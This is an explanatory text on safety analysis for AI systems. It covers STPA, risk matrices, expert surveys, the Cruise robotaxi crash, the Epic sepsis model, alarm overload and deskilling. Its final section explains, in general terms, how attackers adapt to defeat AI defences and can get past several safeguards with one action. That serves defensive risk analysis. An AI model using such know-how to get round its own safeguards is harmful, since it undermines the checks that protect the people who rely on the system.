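System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed in the late 2000s, treats accidents as the result of inadequate control over a process, whether or not any part has failed. People, software and organisations exercise that control by issuing commands and receiving feedback. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) stresses that an AI system can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard.

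The published grid detector only raises an alarm. For this worked example, suppose that a utility lets a later version open circuit breakers by itself.

The first step is to name the losses and the hazards. The utility wants to prevent deaths and injuries from shock or fire, loss of supply to people who depend on it, and damage to equipment. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) restates the method's rule that a hazard must be a state of the whole system, and not one that the system normally needs to work. A live line is therefore not a hazard in itself. Hazards include a fallen line that stays live, a sound line that goes dead while a home ventilator depends on it, and a line that becomes live while a crew is repairing it.

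In the second step, analysts draw the control structure, which shows what each person or system can control and what information each receives. Here, the model can open a breaker. The control-room operator can open or close it and switch the model to alarm-only mode. Engineers set the model's sensitivity and retrain it, and repair crews report by radio when a line is clear. The model receives electrical measurements and the breaker's position, while the operator sees the model's alarms and takes calls from customers. Even this rough sketch shows that the model has no information about what a line supplies or whether anyone is working on it.

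The third step is to examine each command for four kinds of unsafe control action. For the model's command to open the breaker, they might be:

| Kind of unsafe action | Example | Resulting hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | A line falls in an ice storm and the model sends no command | The fallen line stays live |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The model cuts a sound line because a large motor has disturbed the current | People lose a supply they depend on |
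| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The model waits thirty seconds to confirm the fault | The fallen line stays live for thirty seconds |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The model keeps the breaker locked open after the crew has repaired the line | People lose a supply they depend on |

The operator's command to close the breaker needs its own table. It may be the more dangerous command, because an operator who closes the breaker too early could kill someone in the repair crew.

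Finally, analysts look for scenarios that explain each unsafe action. Barrett and colleagues sort the possible causes by their place in the control loop, such as the controller's decision rule, its picture of the process, the sensors, the equipment that carries out commands, and delays. A catalogue is useful at this step. In the ice storm, "insufficient data representation" could mean that the network has learned to treat ice as normal. A sensor could also have lost power, or the storm could have cut the link to the breaker.

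Other scenarios involve no fault in the equipment. After a week of false trips, an operator switches the model to alarm-only mode, and the next shift does not notice. Or the model correctly opens the breaker, customers complain, and an operator used to false trips closes it again without sending anyone to look. The utility could make alarm-only mode expire after an hour and require a crew to inspect the line before anyone restores power. An analyst who examined only the network would not see the need for either rule.

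The example also has no obvious safe state. Making the model more sensitive would leave fewer fallen lines live but cut power to more homes. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a design for refuelling ships with hydrogen that avoids this difficulty. AI forecasts how a leak will spread so that operators can act early, but a conventional system shuts everything down when the gas reaches a flammable concentration, whatever the forecast. The AI is therefore outside the safety function, unlike the invented grid detector.

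### What analysts have found with STPA

*Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* (Foote, McClatchy and colleagues, 2025) applied STPA to the kind of machine that Wegener and colleagues had studied. The machine's software produces a new treatment plan during each session, based on that day's scan. Seven staff at a Boston hospital identified 119 control actions and 496 ways in which these could be unsafe. Most of these came from people's interactions with the system, not from system failures. The most frequent causes were distraction or accidental omission (20.1%), rushing (17.2%) and poor training (15.9%). These are percentages of entries in the team's analysis, not of incidents, so they show where the team expected trouble. Nobody on the team had experience of the machine's adaptive treatments when the study began, but the team drew on the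 first year of treatments as the work went on.

The team set aside 257 of the unsafe actions because existing checks should detect them. That choice is questionable because one of the study's main findings was that staff may not review all the information in front of them. Foote and colleagues could not measure whether their new safeguards reduced errors, because they changed the workflow and the analysis at the same time. Hindmarsh and colleagues list an earlier STPA of the same type of machine that found only 119 unsafe actions. The installations differed, but analysts probably also vary in how finely they divide the work.

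Two comparisons suggest that STPA complements the older methods. The first, by Pawlicki and colleagues (2016) and cited by Foote and colleagues, concluded that analysts should not expect FMEA and STPA to give the same results. In the second, *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) combined STPA with SHARD to analyse a robot that would hold patients with limited upper-body strength in position for a breast X-ray. In SHARD, analysts take each step of a process and ask what happens if it is omitted, unwanted, early, late or wrong in value. The team tightened 19 safety requirements and added eight. It traced 13 of these 27 changes to SHARD alone, seven to STPA alone and seven to both.

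The small overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team used SHARD for technical and procedural deviations and STPA for the actions of patients and radiographers, so the results were bound to differ. The team also worked from a model of the procedure and had no deployed robot to check it against. Still, a study of components could easily miss some of the findings. For instance, a radiographer might confirm too early that a patient is ready, while the robot's software treats the confirmation as reliable.

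STPA is less helpful inside a neural network. An analyst can record that the model might miss a fault, but the control diagram does not show which ones. Senczyszyn and colleagues tried to address this for a simulated drone whose controller had learned to fly by trial and error. They divided the mission into phases, identified unsafe actions for one phase, obstacle avoidance, and ran tests to look for the causes. The drone got past the obstacle in every flight in still air, in 95% of flights at a wind speed of 4.5 metres per second, in 55% at 9 and in 40% at 18. Most of the failures they examined came from avoidance manoeuvres of the wrong size.

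The tests exposed a weakness, which Senczyszyn and colleagues traced to a lack of wind in training. They judge the drone safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with winds of up to 4.5 metres per second. That conclusion is harder to accept, because even in still air the drone came within 0.25 metres of the obstacle, which their own analysis had defined as a hazard. They also based the results for still air and for winds of 9 metres per second on only 20 flights each.

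The method is also time-consuming. The Boston team met for an hour a month for a year, and each member spent several more hours on the analysis between meetings. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts. Both that paper and *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) propose using language models for some of the work. That may save time, but a language model has no special knowledge of local practice, such as how the night shift responds after a week of false alarms.

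### Severity, likelihood and the risk matrix

STPA identifies hazards without estimating how likely they are. The STPA studies in the radiotherapy review gave no risk scores, and Foote and colleagues ranked unsafe actions only by how easily staff would detect them. A utility with 500 scenarios and a limited budget needs a way to choose among them.

Analysts usually rate hazards with a risk matrix. They place each hazard in a severity class and a likelihood class, and the cell where the two meet gives a rating such as low, medium or high. The United Kingdom's National Risk Register uses a matrix to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks.

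The names of the classes mean little without their definitions. Under US aviation policy, an accident that kills three people is already "catastrophic". In the scheme that Khlaaf uses for AI, "occasional" means between one in a thousand and one in ten, but in one common set of bands for medical devices it means between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000.

Wide classes can also put hazards in the wrong order. Suppose a matrix has a likelihood class running from one in a thousand to one in ten per year, and its top severity class starts at ten deaths. One hazard has a 9% chance each year of killing nine people, or 0.81 expected deaths a year. Another has a 0.11% chance each year of killing ten, or 0.011 expected deaths a year. Both fall in the same likelihood class, so the matrix ranks the second hazard higher, although the first would kill over 70 times as many people on average.

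Ratings also depend on how analysts divide up the hazards. A missed fault with a probability of one in 500 falls into the class just described. If the team instead lists its five equally likely causes separately, each has a probability of one in 2,500 and falls into a lower class. The matrix then shows five minor problems, although the total risk is the same. This matters for AI because the compilers of the catalogues disagree about how broad an entry should be.

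Risk matrices remain popular because they are quick to use and people without statistical training can debate them. They are reasonable for a first sorting of hazards if the team records the estimates behind each cell, but they are a poor basis for a decision that depends on which side of a boundary between risk categories a hazard falls.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment replaces the classes with calculated probabilities. In the nuclear industry, analysts work out which sequences of events could damage a reactor core and how likely each sequence is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the method does not transfer directly to AI. Engineers can assess a power network by mapping its generators, transformers and breakers and combining their failure rates, but they cannot divide a neural network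 into components in the same way, and its behaviour may change with each update.

The adapted method is for general-purpose AI. Assessors start with features of the system, such as its capabilities and the tools it can use, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. A workbook then combines the results into a report card.

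Broad bands reflect uncertainty better than precise figures, but the uncertainty grows with each step in a chain of events. If each of three steps has a probability between one in 100 and one in ten, the probability of all three lies between one in a million and one in a thousand. A regulator might accept the lower figure and reject the higher one. The written assumptions may be more useful than the result, because they show which step needs better evidence.

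*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) argues that analysts should build scenarios and estimate probabilities together. It criticises the habit of treating a model's test scores as a measure of risk, since the scores are only one input. Even if the utility knew its detector's accuracy precisely, it could not estimate the risk without also knowing how often lines fall, how quickly a crew arrives and how many people walk past in the meantime.

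### Asking experts when there is no record

Some of these inputs have no historical record, so analysts ask experts. For example, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about AI risks in general, using the 24 categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository. The survey ran between September and November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. 214 people completed all three rounds.

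For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was in the five years to September 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. If organisations and governments added no further AI-specific safeguards, the average estimated probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, the average estimate stayed above 10% for five risks and was at least 5% for all 24.

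There is a case for reading these numbers as probabilities. The experts gave them as probabilities, for stated outcomes and a fixed period, after seeing one another's reasons. Saeri and colleagues report that the averages are within an order of magnitude of estimates from forecasting platforms. Decision-makers who reject the figures still have to guess the likelihood, even if nobody writes it down, when they decide how much to spend on prevention.

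The case against is stronger, and much of it comes from the study itself. Saeri and colleagues state that the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The participants were AI risk specialists, some self-nominated, and they rated only their own areas, where their concern may be greatest. In earlier research, such specialists often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records did. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, although for a far worse catastrophe of 800 million deaths. The financial threshold also makes 10% less startling, since some AI risks already cause over $10 billion of damage a year.

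The survey is better evidence that many specialists consider disaster a serious possibility than of how likely disaster is. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web summary, says that 18 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, and both it and the paper argue that most risk-governance frameworks would treat such a level as intolerable. That argument works only if the probabilities are roughly right, and an error of one order of magnitude would turn 10% into 1%. The ranking is not very firm either, because the average severity scores of the top five risks range only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5.

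The survey is also of little use to a single utility, because it groups utilities with shops, warehouses and transport, and an accident that killed 50 people would reach only its middle level of harm. A utility would learn more by testing its own engineers' judgement on questions with known answers, then asking them about specific steps in a scenario. Touzet and colleagues likewise recommend structured questioning with calibration.

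### Whether to put numbers on systematic failures

Khlaaf holds that analysts cannot quantify the new kinds of failure in learned models as they could for older equipment. Barrett and colleagues cite work arguing that classic probabilistic methods cannot handle loss of control in complex systems that include AI, though some of that work calls for new probabilistic methods rather than abandoning the probabilistic approach. The worry is that numerical estimates would be falsely precise, because a systematic failure occurs only as often as the conditions that trigger it.

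Touzet and colleagues want estimates wherever possible, because without them nobody can weigh one risk against another or against the cost of reducing it. The grid example supports this view. Engineers have to choose how sensitive to make the detector, and a more sensitive setting leaves fewer fallen lines live but cuts power to more homes. They cannot choose sensibly without some idea of how often each would happen.

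Much of the disagreement disappears once analysts separate known triggers from unknown ones. Suppose weather records show two ice storms a year, and one storm in twenty brings down a line. If the model and the relay miss every such fault, a fallen line will stay live about once in ten years. This estimate of a systematic failure is useful and doesn't require a failure rate for the network. But analysts can't make a similar calculation for a trigger that nobody has identified. The total for the known scenarios is therefore a minimum, and presenting it as the risk of the whole system is misleading.

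Some safeguards do not depend on a probability. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists several, including making a system stronger than necessary, designing it to fail safely and dividing it into compartments so that damage cannot spread. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they examined, including nuclear power and aviation, combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilistic estimates of other risks. They recommend the same for AI, but acknowledge that today's opaque models make firm guarantees difficult.

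For the invented detector, the utility could fit a physical lock on the breaker to guarantee that nobody restores power while a crew is on the line. It could not guarantee that the model would detect every fallen line. Conventional relays miss many of these faults, which is why the utility wanted the model, so it would still have to estimate how many the model misses and decide whether that risk is tolerable.

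## Accidents and unintended consequences

An AI system can cause harm without an attacker through an accident or an unintended consequence. In an accident, the system fails or performs worse than its developers intended. In an unintended consequence, the system works as specified, but harm still results. For example, it is an accident if the line-monitoring model misses a fallen line in an ice storm and someone touches the wire. It is an unintended consequence if someone touches the wire during a thirty-second delay that the designers asked for.

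Accidents and unintended consequences need different remedies. Engineers can prevent accidents by bringing the system closer to its specification, for example with more training data or a spare sensor. Neither would shorten the thirty-second delay, which will last until somebody changes the specification.

The specification here is what the developer tells users the system will do. Training targets are narrower, so a model can meet its training target perfectly and still not do what the developer said it would. Any harm that results is an accident.

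In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) derived six categories of harm from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, and tested them on a random sample of 200. Three of the categories involve no intent to harm. "AI failures" are accidents. "Integration harm" is an unintended consequence that occurs when a working system does not suit its setting. "Failures of human oversight" can be either. AI failures are the most prominent category in the database, but Hoffmann suspects that integration harm is under-represented because the database relies on journalists, who favour dramatic events. A gradual loss of skill among hospital staff, for example, would probably never appear in it.

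### How accidents happen

The ice storm is an example of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Distribution shift can occur when a model is moved to a new place, or when equipment, climate or patients change over time. Users may not notice the shift, because the model still produces an answer in the usual form.

Rare cases are a problem even when the training data come from the right place. Suppose a utility tests its model on 10,000 recordings, five of which show a line falling in ice. A model that misses all five and gets everything else right scores 99.95%, so a high overall score is almost no evidence that the model can detect lines falling in ice.

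Accidents can also start with a poor specification, when developers turn a sensible purpose into the wrong rules or training target. Hoffmann describes an algorithm in Arkansas that set the hours of home care for people with disabilities. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of beneficiaries. People complained, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

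Many designs rely on a person to take over when the system reaches its limits. Hoffmann reports that US road-safety investigators found many crashes in which driver-assistance software had returned control to the driver less than one second before impact. Drivers typically need two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

### The Cruise robotaxi crash

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed their findings with the California Public Utilities Commission. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the timelines and drew the safety lessons that were outside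 the scope of the commissioned reports.

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk against the signal. The taxi predicts that she will clear its lane in time, and keeps accelerating. |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way, and she stops in the next lane in front of a human-driven Nissan. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane. The taxi is about 21.5 feet from the point where it will hit her. |
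| −0.25 | The taxi sends its first braking and steering commands. |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph and then runs over her. |
| 1.8 | The taxi stops, and almost immediately moves off again with her underneath. |
| 5.8 | The software detects that the wheels are turning at different rates and orders a stop. |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest. |

The planning software checked whether the pedestrian or the Nissan would cross the taxi's own path. It did not check whether they might hit each other, although the paths it had predicted for them were consistent with a collision.

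A second error occurred at impact. The pedestrian was largely hidden from the laser sensors, which detected only a raised leg pointing towards the next lane, and the collision software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The taxi was programmed to make an emergency stop and stay there after a frontal impact, but to pull over into the outermost lane, away from traffic, after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it set off again.

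Remote staff in Arizona had no time to take over. The taxi moved again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, and it was already pulling over when they connected. Without the wheel problem, it might have dragged the woman up to 100 feet.

The crash was an accident even though Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to it. Khlaaf uses a standard definition under which a system fails if it cannot perform a required function within specified limits, whether or not any part is broken. Koopman calls such weaknesses "functional insufficiencies" and concludes that analysts must look for them as well as for defects.

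The reports and Koopman differ on whether the taxi could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have, and that the taxi might not have either, even if it had reacted to the first collision. The second conclusion is hard to accept because Exponent's own figures show that braking at any point up to 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact, and the Nissan had hit her about two seconds before that. Koopman adds that a person stopping in a traffic lane was already a warning sign. Nobody disputes the dragging, and Exponent itself wrote that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

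The commissioned inquiry had limits. Smith (2024) notes that the law firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Exponent did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. These limits matter more for questions of blame than for the timings, which come largely from the vehicle's recordings.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise later dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

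### A sepsis model at new hospitals

In sepsis, the body's extreme response to an infection damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before independent researchers had evaluated it adequately.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, far below Epic's own figures. AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. At the alert setting studied, the model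 missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%), of which only 843, about one in eight, involved sepsis.

Part of the problem was that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that this definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. The model also used antibiotic orders to make its predictions. Doctors usually order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so some alerts could only repeat what the doctor knew.

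Distribution shift was the other part of the problem. A later study of nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the Epic model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across published evaluations.

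These results are for a model that Epic has since replaced with a second version, released in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that hospitals can tune the new version on their own records and that it uses a clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The new version's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and it did better at every site. The 2021 figure of 0.63 is not directly comparable because the two studies defined sepsis differently.

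The new model still behaves differently from place to place. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system would have to set the alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting might miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alarms. The model is also unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began before the model could produce a usable score. Every site had tuned the model on local records, so the study cannot show how it performs without local tuning.

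An Epic spokesperson quoted by Vaidya said the company already advises customers to validate and customise such models locally. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. But poor results at new sites are not inevitable. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* that a model from Duke University's health system kept its performance in another organisation's emergency departments.

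### Over-reliance

People often treat a machine's output as more objective and accurate than it is. This tendency, known as automation bias, can make human review ineffective even when the review process seems adequate. Hoffmann describes voice-recognition software that a testing company used to detect cheating in English exams for UK visa applicants. The software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious, and two members of staff had to agree before the company declared a result invalid. Such a high proportion should have alerted the staff to a fault, but they declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas and began deportations.

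The software in that case was faulty, but over-reliance can also make a working tool harmful. NarxCare, a US system, gives doctors and pharmacists a score for each patient's risk of misusing opioids. Its maker says the score should inform decisions, not replace them. But many states require doctors to consult the system before prescribing, and in some the police can see its data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licences follow the scores closely, and some patients in severe pain struggle to get medicine they need. Telling these doctors about automation bias would achieve little, because they have good reasons to defer to the score.

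Even where over-reliance on an AI system has a psychological cause, there is no reliable remedy. Hoffmann cites research in which explanations of a system's output made over-reliance worse. In other research, people who knew more about AI distrusted its advice too much and so made less accurate decisions.

### Why most alarms can be false

An accurate detector can still produce mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a line-monitoring model makes 10,000 checks a day, and one of them involves a real fault. The model detects 99% of faults (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of sound lines (its specificity). It would then raise about 100 false alarms a day and at most one correct alarm.

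Over 100 days, an AI system that checks lines for faults makes a million checks, 100 of which involve a fault. It correctly raises an alarm for 99 of these faults and misses one. It also raises false alarms on 1% of the other 999,900 checks, or 9,999 in total. Operators therefore receive 10,098 alarms, about 99% of which are false.

The general formula, with the base rate meaning the share of checks that involve a real fault, is:

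Share of alarms that are real = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Perfect sensitivity would add only one correct alarm in 100 days. Specificity matters far more, and would have to reach about 99.99% before half the alarms were real. A second check with the same accuracy, run only on signals that had already raised an alarm, would have a similar effect, leaving 98 real alarms and about 100 false ones. However, this works only if the two checks make different mistakes, and the second check would miss one more fault.

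Without such a change, operators get an alarm roughly every 14 minutes, day and night, and about one a day is real. They will probably start to silence alarms without looking, even if the detector meets its specification.

Sepsis is far more common than a fallen line, so the proportions in hospitals are less extreme. At the setting that catches 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients Epic's new model flagged had sepsis. But the model scores patients repeatedly, and Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case that begins within the next 12 hours. Hospitals can suppress repeat alerts for the same patient, which reduces interruptions but does not make any alert more accurate.

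### Loss of skill

If people rely on a system for long enough, they may get worse at doing the work without it. One study of colonoscopy has dominated recent discussion of this in medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancers. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen, and in randomised trials it has generally helped doctors find more adenomas.

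Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied colonoscopies performed without AI assistance at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced AI software in late 2021 for a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. The team compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 procedures with the software in place. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

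Before they had the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%), compared with 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. This fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. Marcin Romańczyk, who led the work, told Rogelberg (2025) that the results surprised him.

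The study's design does not rule out other explanations. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the second period, and the centres used the spare capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. Their colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so both the patients and the pace of work may have changed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could strongly affect how much they found. Zhou also questions whether the results apply in the United States, where the target detection rate is 35%.

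The colonoscopies with AI in the second period are another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, which is also below the original 28.4%, although the difference was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues infer that earlier trials may have exaggerated the software's benefit because AI had already weakened the skills of the doctors in the comparison group. But a change in patients or workload would explain the pattern at least as well, since it would lower detection both with and without AI.

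Later evidence on deskilling is more reassuring. A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI continued to improve over three years, which an accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called a "reassuring signal". Researchers in Norway have since run a prospective trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, to test whether doctors' detection of larger polyps changes as they use the software. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent and cites a prospective trial that found neither improvement nor decline. *Augmentation or erosion*, another 2026 review, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill in only one study, the Polish one.

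*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, notes that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it, and suggests that the software may draw attention to tiny, mostly harmless growths at the expense of dangerous ones. This would be an unintended consequence, because the software would raise the detection rate, as promised, while defeating its purpose. However, Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 22 randomised trials in which doctors found advanced growths more often with AI (12.7% of patients) than without it (11.5%). No trial has yet shown that the software reduces cancer or deaths.

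This evidence does not establish that AI makes doctors worse at colonoscopy. Hospitals still have good reason to measure regularly how well doctors perform without AI, since the software will sometimes be unavailable.

### Feedback loops

A model can influence the data later used to evaluate and retrain it. The clinical definition of sepsis requires both organ dysfunction and suspected infection. Researchers usually infer the suspicion from orders for antibiotics and a laboratory culture. Suppose a sepsis model raises an alert for a patient whose organs are failing for some other reason, and the doctor responds by ordering a culture and antibiotics. The records now meet the definition of sepsis, so the false alarm counts as a correct prediction. If the hospital later retrains the model on those records, the new version learns from a mislabelled case.

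A feedback loop can also make a correct alert look false. If the alert leads to treatment so early that the patient's organs never fail, the records show no sepsis.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their study could have overstated the new model's accuracy in the first of these ways. They think the effect was limited, because recorded sepsis rates did not change when the model was introduced and the hospitals were already using alerts from the old version. They would have preferred to run both models without showing anyone the results, but the hospitals depended on the alerts to care for patients. Clean evidence is much easier to collect before staff rely on a system.

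### Hard cases

Most accidents would not have happened if the system had done everything its specification says, whereas unintended consequences still would have. Whether meeting the specification would have prevented a given harm can depend on what counts as the system.

An operator who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms about fallen power lines may then dismiss a real one, and someone may die as a result. The detector worked, since it raised the alarm and its rate of false alarms was within specification, so the death is an unintended consequence if only the detector is considered. But the utility may have specified a service that includes the operator, such as cutting the power to any fallen line within five minutes. That service failed, so the death is an accident under the utility's specification.

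Both descriptions are correct, but they lead to different responses. An investigator who sees only an accident may blame the operator and order more training. But the procedure required someone to investigate about 100 alarms a day, nearly all of them false, and few people could keep that up. The better remedy is to add a limit on false alarms to the specification. Analysts should therefore examine both the detector and the wider service, and ask whether anyone could check every alarm before they count those checks as a safeguard.

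The Cruise crash is easier to classify, but it raises a similar problem. The dragging was an accident, because the taxi would have stayed still if its software had recognised a frontal impact. If a side impact had instead left a cyclist caught under the car, the software would have classified the impact correctly, followed its rule and pulled over, dragging the cyclist even though every part had worked as designed. Better impact detection would have prevented the dragging in the actual crash, but it would have left the dangerous rule in place.

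If months of using an AI system have dulled a doctor's attention, and the doctor then misses an adenoma on a day when the system is off, the harm is still an unintended consequence of the system. An analysis that covers only the hours when the software is on would leave out this harm.

### What a desk analysis could have foreseen

Alarm overload is the easiest of these harms to predict. An analyst needs only the detector's accuracy and a rough estimate of how common the fault is. Even if that estimate were off by a factor of ten, more than 90% of the alarms in the example would be false. A design that gives the driver less than a second to take control is almost as easy to rule out, because researchers have measured drivers' reaction times for decades.

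Desk analysis can identify over-reliance and loss of skill as possible risks, but it can't determine how large the effects will be. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy warned about deskilling in 2019, two years before the Polish centres introduced their software, but nobody could have calculated from that warning whether detection would fall by six percentage points or not at all. Similarly, an analyst can trace how an alert might create a feedback loop by altering the records, but needs data to tell whether the effect matters.

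If Epic had disclosed its first model's use of billing codes and antibiotic orders, a careful reader of the documentation could have questioned both. The reader could also have predicted that results would vary between hospitals, but finding out how well the model would work at a given hospital required that hospital's own data. Epic tells customers about the new version's first-hour problem, and a hospital can use its existing records to count how many of its patients would go without a usable score.

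A safety analysis can identify a hazard without predicting the exact sequence of events that leads to it. Cruise staff used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" about the demand that the taxi should have tracked the pedestrian through the collision. They had a point about the exact sequence, which involved a hit-and-run driver, an obscured sensor and a mislabelled map. The crash was also the first pedestrian injury involving one of the company's vehicles in more than five million miles. With a method such as STPA, however, analysts start from the command to move and ask when it would be dangerous, and one obvious case is just after the vehicle has hit someone.

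Koopman argues that the taxi should at least have needed permission from remote staff before moving again. That rule would protect a trapped person regardless of what caused the collision or whether the map was right. It would also leave cars blocking the road after harmless bumps, and San Francisco was already unhappy about Cruise vehicles obstructing traffic and emergency crews.

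## Adversarial attack

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system misbehave through its inputs, its training data or its supply chain. The resulting harm can look just like an accident. If a monitoring model misses a fallen power line, the line is equally dangerous whether ice confused the model or somebody tampered with its sensors. But analysts cannot estimate how often attacks will happen in the same way they estimate how often ice will form.

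### Why likelihood means something different

A very low error rate in normal testing is little evidence that a model can resist attack, because attackers search for the inputs it gets wrong. Suppose a model misreads one in a million of the signals that a fallen power line could produce. In ordinary use, where faults have causes such as weather, that flaw might never matter. An attacker, however, needs only to find one such signal and feed it to the model.

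Unlike ice storms, attackers can also adapt to a utility's defences, so a defence that has stopped every known attack may still fail against someone who has studied it. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's current taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes how two researchers got round ten methods of detecting manipulated inputs. Another team later defeated 13 published defences against such inputs by designing attacks specifically for those defences.

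Combining safeguards is also less reliable, because an attacker who knows about two of them can look for a single action that defeats both. Safeguards that fail independently in ordinary use may then fail at the same time.

An analyst can split the likelihood of harm from an attack into three parts:

Likelihood of harm = chance that someone tries × chance that the attempt succeeds × chance that success leads to harm

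Engineers can partly test how likely an attack is to succeed, and ordinary safety analysis covers the consequences. The chance that someone attempts an attack depends on people's motives, and it rises when success looks easy. One well-publicised attack could take the number of attempts from none to many within a week, even though the system has not changed. A rating of "improbable" in a risk matrix is therefore a judgement about today's attackers, and it can go out of date much faster than an estimate of how often ice storms occur.

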